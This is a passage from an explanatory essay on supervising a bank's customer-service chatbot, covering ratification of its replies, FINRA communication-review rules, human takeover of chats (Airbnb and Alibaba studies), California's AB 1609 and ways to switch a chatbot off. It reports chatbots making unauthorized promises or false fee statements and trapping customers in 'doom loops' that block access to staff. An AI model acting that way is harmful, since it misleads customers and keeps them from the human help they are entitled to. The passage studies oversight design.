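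Ratification does not bind a person who did not know the material facts and did not realize they were missing. If the manager saw only a summary that read "fee query resolved" and had no reason to suspect that the chatbot had promised a refund, he has not ratified the refund. But a manager who clicks "approve all" on 4,000 conversations that he knows he has not read may be taking the risk of whatever they contain, so his click could bind the bank even though nobody checked the replies.

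Ratification can also come too late. Suppose the chatbot, without authority, agrees to sell a customer 1,000 dollars at a fixed rate. If she withdraws the next morning, the bank cannot hold her to the deal by ratifying it that afternoon. It also can't wait a week and then ratify only if the rate has moved in its favor, since a material change in circumstances can make it unfair to bind her. Nor can the bank ratify only the parts it likes, because ratifying a transaction means accepting all of it.

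The rules on ratification determine what the parties owe each other. They do not require that the person ratifying an act could have stopped it, and ratification would have little purpose if they did. A bank can therefore ratify a chatbot's reply that it had no chance to approve beforehand. Using "approval" for both ratification and permission given in advance would hide whether anyone could have stopped the reply before the customer read it, which is the difference that matters to her.

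### What the customer has already done

Ratifying a chatbot's reply after it is sent can change what the bank owes the customer, but not what she did after reading it. If the chatbot promised her a refund, the bank can honor the promise. But if it wrongly told her that the Seville branch opened on Sundays and she took a taxi there, the bank can only reimburse the fare.

Even if the bank refuses to ratify a chatbot's false statement, a customer who reasonably relied on it may still have a claim for her loss, as Moffatt did.

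The two routes can lead to different sums. Suppose the chatbot wrongly says that withdrawals abroad are free, and a customer pays a 9 euro fee to withdraw 300 euros. If she could have paid by card at no cost, relying on the chatbot cost her 9 euros. If the seller took only cash and she would have made the withdrawal anyway, her reliance arguably cost her nothing. But if the bank had adopted the chatbot's statement as a promise, it would owe her the 9 euros in both cases.

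Her reliance also has to be reasonable, and the bank can influence this. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes may not help the bank much when she asks about its own fees, because she has few better places to ask. The bank has a stronger argument if the reply tells her to check the fee in the app before she withdraws cash and links to the right page. If a correction reaches her before she goes to the machine, she can hardly rely on the old answer, which is another reason to review quickly. A label such as "approved by our staff" makes trusting the reply more reasonable, so a bank that uses it on replies it checks only afterwards, if at all, gives customers a better case against it.

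### When silence counts as consent

Another way to describe later review as approval is to treat silence as consent. The bank might send every conversation to a supervisor, allow 48 hours for objections, and record any conversation without an objection as approved.

Silence can be consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), gives the example of a chairman who announces a change to the next board meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have consented, because they know that he is asking for their consent and that they have a limited time to object. Objecting is also easy and would not have terrible consequences for them.

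The bank's supervisor, by contrast, can read just under 3% of the month's replies, at 15 seconds each. The supervisor's silence about the other 97% means only that nobody has read them. Even if the bank hired enough people to read every reply, customers would already have received the replies by then. The reviewers' silence could permit the chatbot to use the same wording again, but only if the chatbot waited for the 48 hours to end before reusing it.

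Customers' silence is no better as evidence, because many of them will not have discovered the error yet.

US brokerage firms sometimes treat customers' silence as consent, known as "negative consent", when they move many accounts to another firm. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA trims pre-review of negative-consent bulk transfer letters*, FINRA lists prior written authorisation from the customer among effective practices for this. A customer who has agreed in advance that silence will count as a yes has made at least one clear decision. Although this practice concerns a customer's silence rather than a supervisor's, a bank could apply the same idea to its staff. Before launch, a person with authority could decide in writing which replies the chatbot may reuse if nobody objects within two days, and that decision would be the approval.

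### What FINRA's current rule requires

FINRA, a private body supervised by the SEC, has had to turn these distinctions into rules. Its Rule 2210 governs what brokerage firms write to investors. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) describes three classes of written communication.

| Class | Recipients | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail customers within 30 days | Required, with exceptions |
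| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days | Not generally required |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Not generally required |

For retail communications, the approver must be a "registered principal", a supervisor with the qualifications FINRA requires for the product. For correspondence and institutional communications, firms can choose other review procedures. All three classes must be fair and balanced, with no false or misleading claims.

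On 10 May 2024, FINRA published an answer about chatbots in its FAQ on the rule. A chatbot's messages may fall under the existing categories of correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them, and the firm must supervise them accordingly. If the chatbot recommends an investment to a retail customer, the SEC's separate rule requiring firms to act in the customer's best interest also applies.

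The 25-customer threshold works well for leaflets but badly for chatbots. Suppose the bank has a US brokerage arm whose chatbot sends 400 customers a month a fixed reply promoting a savings plan. The reply passes 25 customers on its second day, so it is a retail communication and needs approval before anyone receives it. If a language model words the promotion differently for each customer, every message goes to one person and looks like correspondence. But one could also argue that all 400 customers received the same promotion in different words, which would make it a retail communication. FINRA's 2024 answer does not settle how similar two replies must be to count as the same communication.

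If each wording counts separately, a principal has to approve the fixed reply before use but not the generated replies, which nobody can read in advance. A firm could then avoid pre-use approval by choosing the less predictable technology, and it is hard to believe that anyone intended this.

Whether a reply crosses the line also depends on what happens after the chatbot first sends it. If 25 customers receive a reply in three weeks and another receives it the next day, the reply crosses the line after the first 25 have already read it. A careful firm would get approval as soon as it expected wider use.

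Two exceptions remove much of the duty. Under one, retail communications "posted on an online interactive electronic forum" do not need a principal's advance approval. FINRA distinguishes static content, which typically stays up for a long time, from interactive content, which is typically a real-time conversation. A chat with a customer looks interactive, but the approved paragraph that a scripted chatbot inserts into it is as static as a web page. The 2024 answer does not mention this exception, so a firm would be taking a risk by relying on it for its chatbot.

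The other exception covers communications that make no financial or investment recommendation and do not promote the firm's products or services. FINRA gives the example of a message that only explains facts about a retirement account. By that standard, a reply that states the fee for selling shares probably needs no prior approval, but one that calls the fee the lowest in the country probably does, and the chatbot can do both in the same sentence.

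FINRA comes closest to approving a system in its filing rules. Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, in addition to approving them internally. They need not refile a template if they change only statistics or other non-narrative information. For example, a fund company can update the returns on a filed fact sheet each quarter without refiling it. A scripted reply with a blank for the current rate would resemble such a template. A generative chatbot changes the narrative itself, so this exclusion gives little support for letting one review cover everything it writes. The exclusion also applies only to filing and does not remove the need for a principal's approval.

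### What Notice 26-14 would change

On 9 July 2026, FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement for a principal to approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures that determine which categories still need such approval. Firms that do not review everything in advance would have to train their staff, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to make sure the procedures are followed. They would also have to keep evidence of these steps and show it to FINRA on request.

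FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider but lets each firm decide how to weigh them. The table shows how the factors apply to two replies from the brokerage arm's chatbot.

| Factor | States the fee for selling shares | Compares the returns of two funds |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the product | Low | Higher |
| Qualifications of whoever prepared the content | The people who tested the chatbot know the fees | They may know little about fund advertising |
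| Recommendation or promotion | No | Probably |
| Product of an affiliate or another company | No | Yes, if another company runs a fund |
| Tailored to an audience or person | Hardly | Yes, if it uses the customer's age or savings |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | No | Yes |
| Medium and distribution | Chat, thousands of customers | Chat, thousands of customers |
| Past problems | None found | One complaint about a missing risk warning |

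A sensible firm would let the chatbot state the fee and would check a sample of those replies later. A principal would approve any comparison of funds in advance, which in practice means that either the chatbot uses fixed text or a person reads each draft.

Holland & Knight (2026) summarise the proposal as ending the prescriptive requirement for approval, while Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* stresses that the proposal would not end review by principals. Both descriptions are right, because FINRA would let firms use some messages without prior approval as long as they supervise them in other ways. FINRA does not claim that reading a message afterwards is a way of approving it, so the argument against calling later review approval still holds. But US brokerage firms would need approval for fewer messages.

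AI was one of FINRA's reasons, because firms said they struggled to apply the present rule to AI-generated messages. This was partly because the required supervision depends on how widely a message spreads and whether it is promotional. The speed and volume of AI-generated messages make the rule harder to apply. Some commenters also found it hard to reconcile mandatory approval by a principal with extensive use of AI to review or approve communications. FINRA asks firms how they use AI for these tasks, but approval, as the term is used here, can only be given by a person.

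Research reports aimed at retail investors would still need review before use. Firms could also keep approving everything in advance if they found that cheaper or more suitable than writing a risk-based procedure.

### Support, caution and the proposal's status

Brokerage firms had asked for this kind of change before the proposal. ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025) reports a call for a risk-based approach to required reviews and approvals of advertising.

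One letter supporting the proposal, *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, comes from a senior advertising supervision principal at the brokerage firm Osaic who approves messages himself. In Mannello's experience, the current rule often requires the same level of review for messages with very different risks, and he would rather spend the time on recommendations, performance claims and complex products. His firsthand account is useful. His case is strong if he almost never had to correct the low-risk messages, but he does not report how often he did.

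ICFDT (2026), a body that certifies people who work in derivatives markets, also supports the change. It considers one of the eight factors unworkable as drafted, because a firm can't tell from a message whether the person behind it is qualified, though it can tell whether the message contains performance data. ICFDT predicts that firms will copy this factor into their procedures and then ignore it. For AI-generated messages, it wants firms to apply the factor to the person who validated the content or supervised the validation, and to record who that was. ICFDT has an interest here, which it discloses, because it sells qualifications. Its suggestion to record the person's identity is still sound, because an approval is hard to question later if nobody can trace it to a person.

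NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, was more cautious. It urged FINRA to keep its modernisation "narrow and targeted" and to put investor protection first. NASAA was writing about FINRA's general review of its rules, a year before Notice 26-14, so its letter cannot be read as opposition to this proposal. Still, removing a general duty to approve is hard to describe as narrow.

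An opponent could also quote FINRA, which concedes that the change may reduce oversight of some communications. FINRA expects no material loss of protection, because the standards for content stay the same and firms remain fully responsible for meeting them. But firms are held responsible mainly after something has gone wrong. The firms with the most messages to approve also have the most to gain from classifying them as low-risk, and FINRA does not specify how many unapproved messages they would have to check afterwards. If they check only a small sample, an error can reach hundreds of customers before anyone sees it.

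The proposal has not changed the rule. FINRA accepted comments until 11 September 2026, and Mondaq notes that any amendment would need a separate filing with the SEC and the SEC's approval. Readers could easily confuse the proposal with a different change to Rule 2210, which the SEC approved on 15 October 2026. That change allows firms to include projected performance and targeted returns in some communications. Mondaq's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns* and Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026) both describe it.

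### Filings before and after first use

FINRA supports its proposal with data on the retail communications that firms had to file with it between 2023 and 2025. Of the 4,501 filed before first use, 24% did not fully comply with the rule, compared with 10% of the 172,898 filed after first use. At first sight, this difference makes prior review look useless.

Most of the failures in the smaller group came from new firms. In their first year of membership, firms must file everything they distribute widely, such as public web pages, at least ten days before using it. Established firms mostly file material about particular products. New firms made 1,295 of the filings before first use, and 889 of these were noncompliant.

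| Filings, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Noncompliant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use, all | 4,501 | about 1,080 | 24% |
| Before first use, new firms | 1,295 | 889 | 69% |
| Before first use, the rest | 3,206 | about 190 | about 6% |
| After first use | 172,898 | about 17,300 | 10% |

FINRA does not publish the 6% figure, which comes from subtracting the new firms' filings from the total. Because FINRA rounded the 24%, the true value lies between 5.3% and 6.7%. So the high overall rate mostly reflects which firms had to file in advance, and it is not evidence against prior filing.

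The 6% does not prove that prior filing works better, either, because the remaining filings concern different products from those that firms file later, and they differ among themselves. Of the filings made before first use, 1,315 contained certain rankings or comparisons of funds, and 13% of these were noncompliant, compared with roughly 10% of other fund communications, which firms generally file after first use. If none of the 1,315 came from new firms, almost all of the other 1,891 filings must have been compliant, but FINRA does not report how many did. "Noncompliant" also covers technical faults, so a missing label may count as much as a misleading promise.

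More importantly, these rates measure how many communications were faulty when FINRA reviewed them, not how many faulty ones reached customers. A firm that files a fund ranking in advance must make any changes FINRA asks for before using it, so customers should never have seen the 176 faulty rankings uncorrected. But customers could already have read the 17,300 faulty communications that firms filed later. Firms have ten business days after first use to file, and in 2025 FINRA took another 15 on average to reply, so a misleading advertisement could circulate for five weeks before FINRA told the firm about the problem.

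Prior filing does not always give FINRA this power. New firms have to wait only ten days, while FINRA's reviews of advance filings took 17 business days on average in 2025, so some new firms may have published before FINRA answered. FINRA still wants to keep the requirement, and it sees the high failure rate among new firms as a sign that the reviews help them. It also wants the one-year period to start at a new firm's first filing, because many firms let months of it pass before they file anything.

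FINRA proposes that firms file fund rankings within ten business days after first use, rather than before it. If firms keep filing at the same rate, about 59 faulty rankings a year would reach customers before FINRA had reviewed them. FINRA acknowledges that investors could then act on misleading information before it is corrected, but considers the risk low.

None of this measures approval inside firms, which is what the main proposal would relax. A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA, so if firms followed the rule, a principal had approved nearly all of the 177,399 communications in both groups. Still, about one in ten did not fully comply, which shows that approval before use misses many compliance problems. The figures cannot show how much more would go wrong without approval, because they lack a comparable group that no principal had approved.

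There is no figure for how many drafts principals reject or correct. Firms could collect one while the present rule still applies by recording, for each category, how often a principal changes a draft and why. As in the tests before launch, if principals corrected none of 300 randomly chosen fee explanations, that would suggest that fewer than 1% need correction. If they corrected one in ten fund comparisons, fund comparisons should still need approval before use.

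## Taking over a conversation from a chatbot

Unlike a review the next day, a takeover can change how a conversation goes. It only works if somebody notices that the customer needs a person and one arrives before the customer gives up.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the bank's chatbot told a customer on Monday that cash withdrawals abroad were free. On Thursday she sees a 9 euro fee on her account, opens the chat and asks for the money back. The chatbot sends her the same line of the price list twice, and she asks to talk to a person.

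The customer's message triggers the escalation. The software should log the escalation's time and reason and put the customer in the queue for a human agent in the same step. Zhao and colleagues report that Airbnb's planning model has to call a tool to escalate, with a code for the reason. This guards against offers of help that the software never acts on.

A customer waiting in the queue needs an honest estimate of the wait and the option of an appointment. The bank also has to decide whom to serve first. Someone who has just lost her card can lose far more by waiting than someone who wants 9 euros back, although order of arrival is easy to defend. Meanwhile, the chatbot can ask for the date of the withdrawal. It should not keep trying to solve the problem, because a customer who gets the price list a third time will doubt that anyone is coming.

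The employee then needs the history. A transcript with seven replies and the customer's messages might run to 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read. He can read a machine-written summary in ten seconds, but a summary such as "customer disputes a withdrawal fee" leaves out that the bank caused the dispute. The summary should therefore quote any statement the customer relied on. The employee also needs Monday's conversation and a list of anything the chatbot has already done, such as opening a complaint. Otherwise the customer has to explain the problem again, and the employee has to rely on her account of what the chatbot wrote.

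When an employee takes over a conversation, the chatbot may already be composing a reply, which can arrive after the employee's first message and contradict it. Program code can prevent this by giving each conversation one owner and checking, just before a message goes out, that its sender is still the owner. The check has to cover actions too, because if the chatbot has already requested a refund and the employee orders another, the customer gets both. The employee should also remain the owner during a pause, because he may need five minutes to look up a fee.

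His first message should make clear that a person has taken over and knows the problem. He could write, "I'm Marco, a member of staff. Our chatbot told you on Monday that this withdrawal would be free. That was wrong, and I'm refunding the 9 euros." If he opens with "How can I help?", the customer will assume that he hasn't read the conversation.

Someone also has to end the takeover. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, the worker who takes over a chat also finishes it. If the bank wants its chatbot to resume, it must first give the chatbot the employee's messages, or the chatbot may tell the customer that the fee stands after all.

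Before closing the conversation, the employee should give the customer a case number. One customer complained to the CFPB that a bank had promised through its chat service to open a dispute but had not done so. A second agent made the same promise but could not provide a case number, and 48 hours later the customer was explaining the problem to a third agent.

### Who notices that a person is needed

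The customer, the software or a supervisor can trigger a takeover, and each of them overlooks different problems.

| Trigger | Works well when | Overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks | She can tell that the chatbot isn't helping | Wrong answers that she believes |
| The software detects a problem | There is a clear sign, such as a failed fee lookup or a forbidden topic | Polite customers, unusual wording, problems that no developer expected |
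| A supervisor steps in | The supervisor is watching | All the conversations that nobody is watching |

On Monday, our customer believed the chatbot, so only the software or a supervisor could have caught the error. A supervisor who knew the fees would have caught it immediately, but only if they were watching that conversation at that moment. If a conversation lasts eight minutes and a supervisor can follow three at a time, the bank would need about 56 supervisors to watch all 200,000 conversations a month, compared with 36 people to approve every reply at 15 seconds each.

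Most organisations therefore rely on customers and software, and both can make two kinds of mistake. A missed escalation is a conversation that should have reached a person under the organisation's rules but stayed with the chatbot. A needless escalation is one that reached a person although the chatbot could have handled it correctly. An organisation cannot count either kind until it has written down which conversations belong with staff. The list might include conversations about suspected fraud or a death in the family, and any in which the customer has plainly asked for a person.

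Suppose 10,000 of the bank's monthly conversations need a person, and an employee spends eight minutes on each takeover. The software could run at its current setting or a more sensitive one.

| Setting | Needed escalations made | Missed | Needless | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present: catches 90%, escalates 6% of the rest | 9,000 | 1,000 | 11,400 | 2,720 |
| More sensitive: catches 97%, escalates 15% of the rest | 9,700 | 300 | 28,500 | 5,090 |

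The sensitive setting avoids 700 missed escalations but takes about 2,370 extra hours, or 3.4 hours for each one avoided. That is reasonable for a customer reporting a stolen card but far too long for one who wants to change the language of the app, so the bank should choose the setting separately for each subject.

Managers will see the cost of needless escalations in the wage bill. Missed escalations can look like success, because a customer who gives up and closes the chat is counted as someone who never needed staff.

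### Monitoring missed escalations at Airbnb

Airbnb's new support chatbot was compared with its old one in a randomised test, with 1,346 users on the new system and 1,328 on the old. The share of replies that transferred users to staff at their request fell from 5.60% with the old chatbot to 3.08% with the new one, and the share that only offered a transfer fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The new chatbot could have been solving more problems, or it could have been keeping people from getting help.

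Zhao and colleagues argue for the more favorable explanation because the share of cases that reached a person barely changed, falling from 8.56% to 8.20%. The old chatbot had apparently mentioned human help much more often than it provided it. The steady share is reassuring, but it would also stay the same if the new system dropped ten urgent cases and added ten trivial ones. Better evidence comes from past conversations that Airbnb ran through both systems. Nearly all of those that the old chatbot had sent to staff at the user's request also went to staff under the new one.

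Airbnb sends the most serious subjects to a person, whatever the planning model decides. Separate classifiers look for safety problems, inappropriate content and attempts to trick the chatbot. Identity checks always go to staff. Airbnb has set the safety classifier to miss fewer problems, even though this causes more false alarms.

The reason codes let the company monitor missed escalations by risk category and by language. It doesn't publish a rate for any category, for a fair reason. Each category except general safety appears in well under one turn in 1,000, so an ordinary sample contains too few cases for a useful estimate.

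The bank would have the same problem. If its chatbot failed to escalate ten fraud reports a month, those ten would be among some 180,000 conversations that never reached a person. Reviewers would have to read more than 46,000 of these at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Searching the log for phrases such as "I didn't make this payment" and reading the matches would be far quicker, but it would miss reports worded differently.

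Some missed escalations look harmless in the log. Zhao and colleagues mention guests with check-in problems, who may need a person even when a relevant help article exists. An accurate article about door codes is not enough for a guest locked out of a flat at midnight. Airbnb staff also review flagged conversations afterwards and contact the customer, so a customer may still get help from a person after a missed escalation.

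### The Alibaba experiment

The most detailed evidence on what takeovers achieve comes from Taobao. In August 2024, Alibaba tested a chatbot built on a language model that could hold a whole support conversation under a worker's supervision. Alibaba used employee numbers to randomly assign the chatbot to 302 of 647 workers, while the other 345 worked without it. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats from the two weeks before the launch and the 17 days after it.

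The chatbot handled only standard problems, mostly about payments. These "AI-eligible" chats made up 5.8% of the total. Workers with the chatbot supervised these chats and handled their other chats themselves, while workers without it handled all their chats. Two algorithms monitored the chatbot's conversations, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests outside the chatbot's abilities. Workers could also step in unprompted.

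In one sample conversation, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The chatbot replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A worker took over, asked for the order number and found that the customer had left a service fee out of the refund request. The chatbot's answer was accurate about the request but didn't help the customer. The worker refunded the rest, and the customer thanked them.

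Across all AI-eligible chats, the chatbot reduced the time taken by about 15%, but ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the chatbot solved problems just as well.

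Meanwhile, in the chats the same workers handled alone, ratings rose slightly, by 0.091 points, and the workers switched away to other chats less often. Because these chats were 94% of the total, the average rating over all chats did not change significantly. A manager who looked only at that average would have missed the unhappy customers in the small group that dealt with the chatbot.

### What happened after each kind of escalation

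Wang and colleagues studied 11,069 chats that the chatbot had begun to see where the ratings fell. They paired each one with a similar chat that a worker without the chatbot had handled entirely. A person took over in 65% of the chats the chatbot had begun.

| Type of chat | Number | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the algorithm found a request beyond the chatbot's abilities | 4,879 (44.1%) | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
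| Emotional escalation: the algorithm found frustration or distrust | 954 (8.6%) | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| Human-initiated escalation: the worker stepped in first | 1,362 (12.3%) | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, on weak evidence | Down 0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35.0%) | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

The durations convert the paper's logarithmic estimates into ordinary percentages, so its 64.6% reduction for chats without escalation becomes 48%.

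Takeovers for technical reasons worked. Customers waited longer than if a person had served them from the start, but they were about as satisfied and came back no more often. Takeovers of conversations with frustrated customers went badly on every measure.

The paper gives too little attention to the last row of the table. Multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating and adding the results gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison. About two thirds of that fall comes from chats that nobody took over, so taking over angry customers' chats faster or more kindly would leave most of it in place.

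Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked how the chatbot communicated, since they did not have to contact Taobao again more often than others. That is plausible, but some of these chats may also have been missed escalations, in which an annoyed customer did not use the words the algorithm was designed to detect. The study does not separate the two problems. A company can fix the first by rewriting the chatbot's style, which can be done in a week, but the second requires a better trigger for escalation.

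### Timing, effort and selection

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of emotional escalations to timing and effort. These takeovers tended to come late in the chat, when frustration had built up, while technical and human-initiated takeovers came earlier. Workers sent 8.9 messages on average after an emotional takeover, compared with about ten after the others. In transcripts rated by a language model, workers communicated proactively in 44% of the emotional takeovers and about 57% of the others. They showed just as much empathy with frustrated customers, but asked fewer questions and offered weaker solutions. The researchers compare this to "learned helplessness", in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

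There is a small difference in effort, but one message fewer in ten seems too little to explain a loss of 0.9 rating points. Workers in emotional takeovers also accounted for only 43% of the exchanges in the whole chat, compared with 65% in technical ones. This gap mostly reflects the late takeover, since the chatbot had already handled more of the conversation, rather than a loss of interest.

Pay may also have played a part. Workers were paid per AI-eligible chat, whether they or the chatbot did the work, so a worker who spent fifteen minutes winning back an angry customer earned no more than one who politely ended the chat in five. The same pay applied to all takeovers, so it cannot explain the whole difference, but it matters most when repairing the conversation takes longest. A bank that copies the arrangement should pay workers for the time a takeover needs.

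The results by escalation type have a more serious problem. The 0.412-point fall is trustworthy because Alibaba assigned workers at random, but escalations were not assigned at random. The comparisons in the table instead match each chat with one that had a similar topic, a customer in a similar mood at the first message, and a worker with a similar record. The matching could not account for what happened after that message.

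Every customer in the emotional group became frustrated, because the algorithm selected them for it. Their partners began in the same mood, but only some of them will have become frustrated with the human worker. Part of the 0.928-point fall therefore comes from comparing a group of frustrated customers with a mixed group. Selection should have the opposite effect in chats without escalation, because these went smoothly enough that neither the algorithm nor the worker intervened, but customers still rated them 0.858 points lower.

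The case for early takeover is also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Ratings fell by 0.40 points less in human-initiated takeovers than in emotional ones, but each estimate is based on fewer than 450 rated chats. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Early takeover probably helps, and it takes few resources to try. Alibaba could test it by having the algorithm escalate at the first sign of annoyance in a random half of chats and wait longer in the rest.

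The system also dates from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. A current model should run into fewer requests it cannot handle, so technical escalations would probably make up less than 44% of chats today. But customers may still mind dealing with a chatbot as much as they did then.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether companies should have specialist supervisors. A specialist might notice trouble sooner, but would spend the day with customers the chatbot had annoyed and would gradually forget how to handle an ordinary case. A rota seems a reasonable compromise for the bank, with each employee supervising for part of the week and answering customers directly for the rest.

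### Customers who cannot reach a person

Alibaba had workers on duty and watching, but the CFPB's 2023 report described bank customers stuck in "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach staff. One person had received a demand for a debt they did not recognise from a company where they had no account, and the company's chat kept telling them to log in. Another, whose credit card payment was due that day, got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected to be charged a late fee.

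These complaints prove that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people who have no trouble with a chatbot rarely write to a regulator. The CFPB also said some companies may benefit when customers struggle to reach a person, because automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive a fee. It warned banks that they could be breaking existing law, but its report did not create a general right to talk to a person.

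California has created a legal right to reach a person, beginning in 2025 with AB 578, which gives customers of food delivery platforms that access when an automated system cannot resolve their problem. AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

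According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue that serve Californians. These businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for a person during regular business hours, on every channel where they offer customer service. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. Once she has reached someone, they must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. They may not pass off a chatbot as human.

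AB 1609 exempts some organisations, including credit reporting agencies, and hospitals when they communicate about care or billing. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* warns that consumers may still try to sue under the state's unfair competition law by arguing that a violation of AB 1609 is an unlawful business practice.

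### The dispute over fixed waiting times

An early version of the bill was stricter. It would have required businesses to connect customers to a person within five minutes and keep their total waiting time to ten minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized these limits because demand for help rises and falls. It also argued that prosecutors would have had to prove violations from complaints alone, because the bill did not require businesses to record response times.

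The bank example shows roughly how much the time limit matters. At the present setting, the bank's 20,400 escalations a month come to about 60 an hour if staff are available for 11 hours a day. At eight minutes each, they keep eight employees fully busy. The figures below come from Erlang C, a standard formula for queues. It assumes that customers arrive at random, that some cases take much longer than others, and that nobody gives up waiting.

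| Employees on duty | Requests an hour | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 35% | 10% |
| 10 | 60 | 12% | 1% |
| 12 | 60 | 1% | Almost none |
| 10 | 72 | 67% | 41% |

To keep late connections to about 1%, the bank needs twelve employees under a five-minute limit and ten under a 15-minute limit. The two extra employees are a noticeable cost but not a ruinous one. Reason Foundation's point about fluctuating demand is stronger. With ten employees, a lasting 20% rise in requests increases the share of customers who wait more than 15 minutes from 1% to 41%. A bank can't hire two people just for a busy afternoon, so under a rigid rule it would have to pay for spare staff all year.

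The legislature met this objection almost completely and left the one about records alone.

| | Early version, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total waiting time | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Strictness | Fixed duty | Good-faith effort |
| Telephone service | Some companies must offer it | No new channel needed |
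| Complaints process | Required | Dropped |
| Penalties | For a pattern of violations | For any violation |
| Record of response times | None | None |

A business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply. A bank that staffed its queue sensibly but had long waits one afternoon would probably be safe. But a prosecutor who suspects that a company never staffed its queue properly may not find a record of how long customers waited. The bank should keep one anyway, because it would be the bank's best proof of good faith and the bank's log already contains the time of each request and takeover.

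Reason Foundation would rather judge companies by whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or by software. A quick connection to someone who can't solve the problem doesn't help much, but solved problems are hard to measure. In the Alibaba chats without a takeover, customers did not come back more often, so a company judging by repeat contacts would have counted them as well served, yet their ratings were 0.858 points lower. Companies would also have a strong incentive to count a problem as solved when the customer had given up.

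Business groups opposed even the softened bill. CalChamber (2026) told senators in June that the bill would raise costs and might make service worse. Some months earlier, CalChamber had argued that time limits would rush employees into mistakes and put customers' data at risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). This is a serious worry for banks, since a fraudster posing as a customer benefits when an employee is rushed. The April version exempted cases where time pressure could lead to fraud. The final law has no such exemption, though its appointment option removes much of the pressure.

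In September the Chamber asked the governor to veto the bill. TecnoAndroid's *California, legge anti chatbot* reports the Chamber's view that the law should guarantee a person only where one is necessary. If the company decides when that is, customers will get stuck in loops again, like those in the CFPB's report, because a chatbot that misinterprets a problem will also fail to detect that it needs a person. Under AB 1609 the customer decides, so companies have to accept some needless escalations.

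The 15-minute limit may help customers less than the law's supporters hope. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes. If customers act as they told the survey, a business could meet the limit while most people in its queue gave up.

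The law also lets the company choose between the two options, so a bank could apparently offer everyone an appointment for the next working day and never connect anybody at once. That would be soon enough for the 9 euro fee, but not for a customer who has just lost a card to a cash machine in Seville. At night, when the chatbot may be the only service running, the law does not require a person at all.

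AB 1609 doesn't specify what the employee must know when joining the conversation, so a company can comply and still make every customer start over. The right to a person also begins only when the customer asks for one. It would have helped our customer on Thursday, when she was arguing about the fee, but not on Monday, when a person could still have stopped her from paying it, because she didn't yet know she needed one.

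## Switching a chatbot off

A takeover corrects only one conversation, so it is not enough when a fault affects everyone who asks the same question. Suppose the bank updates its chatbot at 10:00 on a Friday, a week after raising its fees, and the update mistakenly connects the chatbot to last year's price list. Everyone who asks about a fee gets an old, lower figure. Fees come up in one conversation in 20, and the chatbot holds about 278 conversations an hour around the clock, so it misinforms about 14 customers an hour until somebody stops it.

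### Four kinds of shutdown

The bank can stop the wrong answers in four ways, and only one of them turns the whole chatbot off.

| Kind of shutdown | What happens at the bank | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | The chat sends everyone to staff | The other 19 customers in 20 lose a service that worked |
| Disabling a topic or action | Staff answer fee questions, and the chatbot answers the rest | The software has to recognise a fee question |
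| Return to an earlier version | Thursday's chatbot comes back | It may have faults of its own |
| Fixed replies | Approved texts replace the language model | Many questions have no approved text |

Disabling fee questions depends on a classifier to recognize them. The classifier may miss a question such as "Will my card cost me anything in Spain?", and if it misses 5% of fee questions, the chatbot still misinforms about 17 customers a day. Disabling an action is more reliable. If the bank's payment system rejects every refund request from the chatbot, no refund goes out, whatever the language model writes. The model may still promise refunds, so its instructions have to change too.

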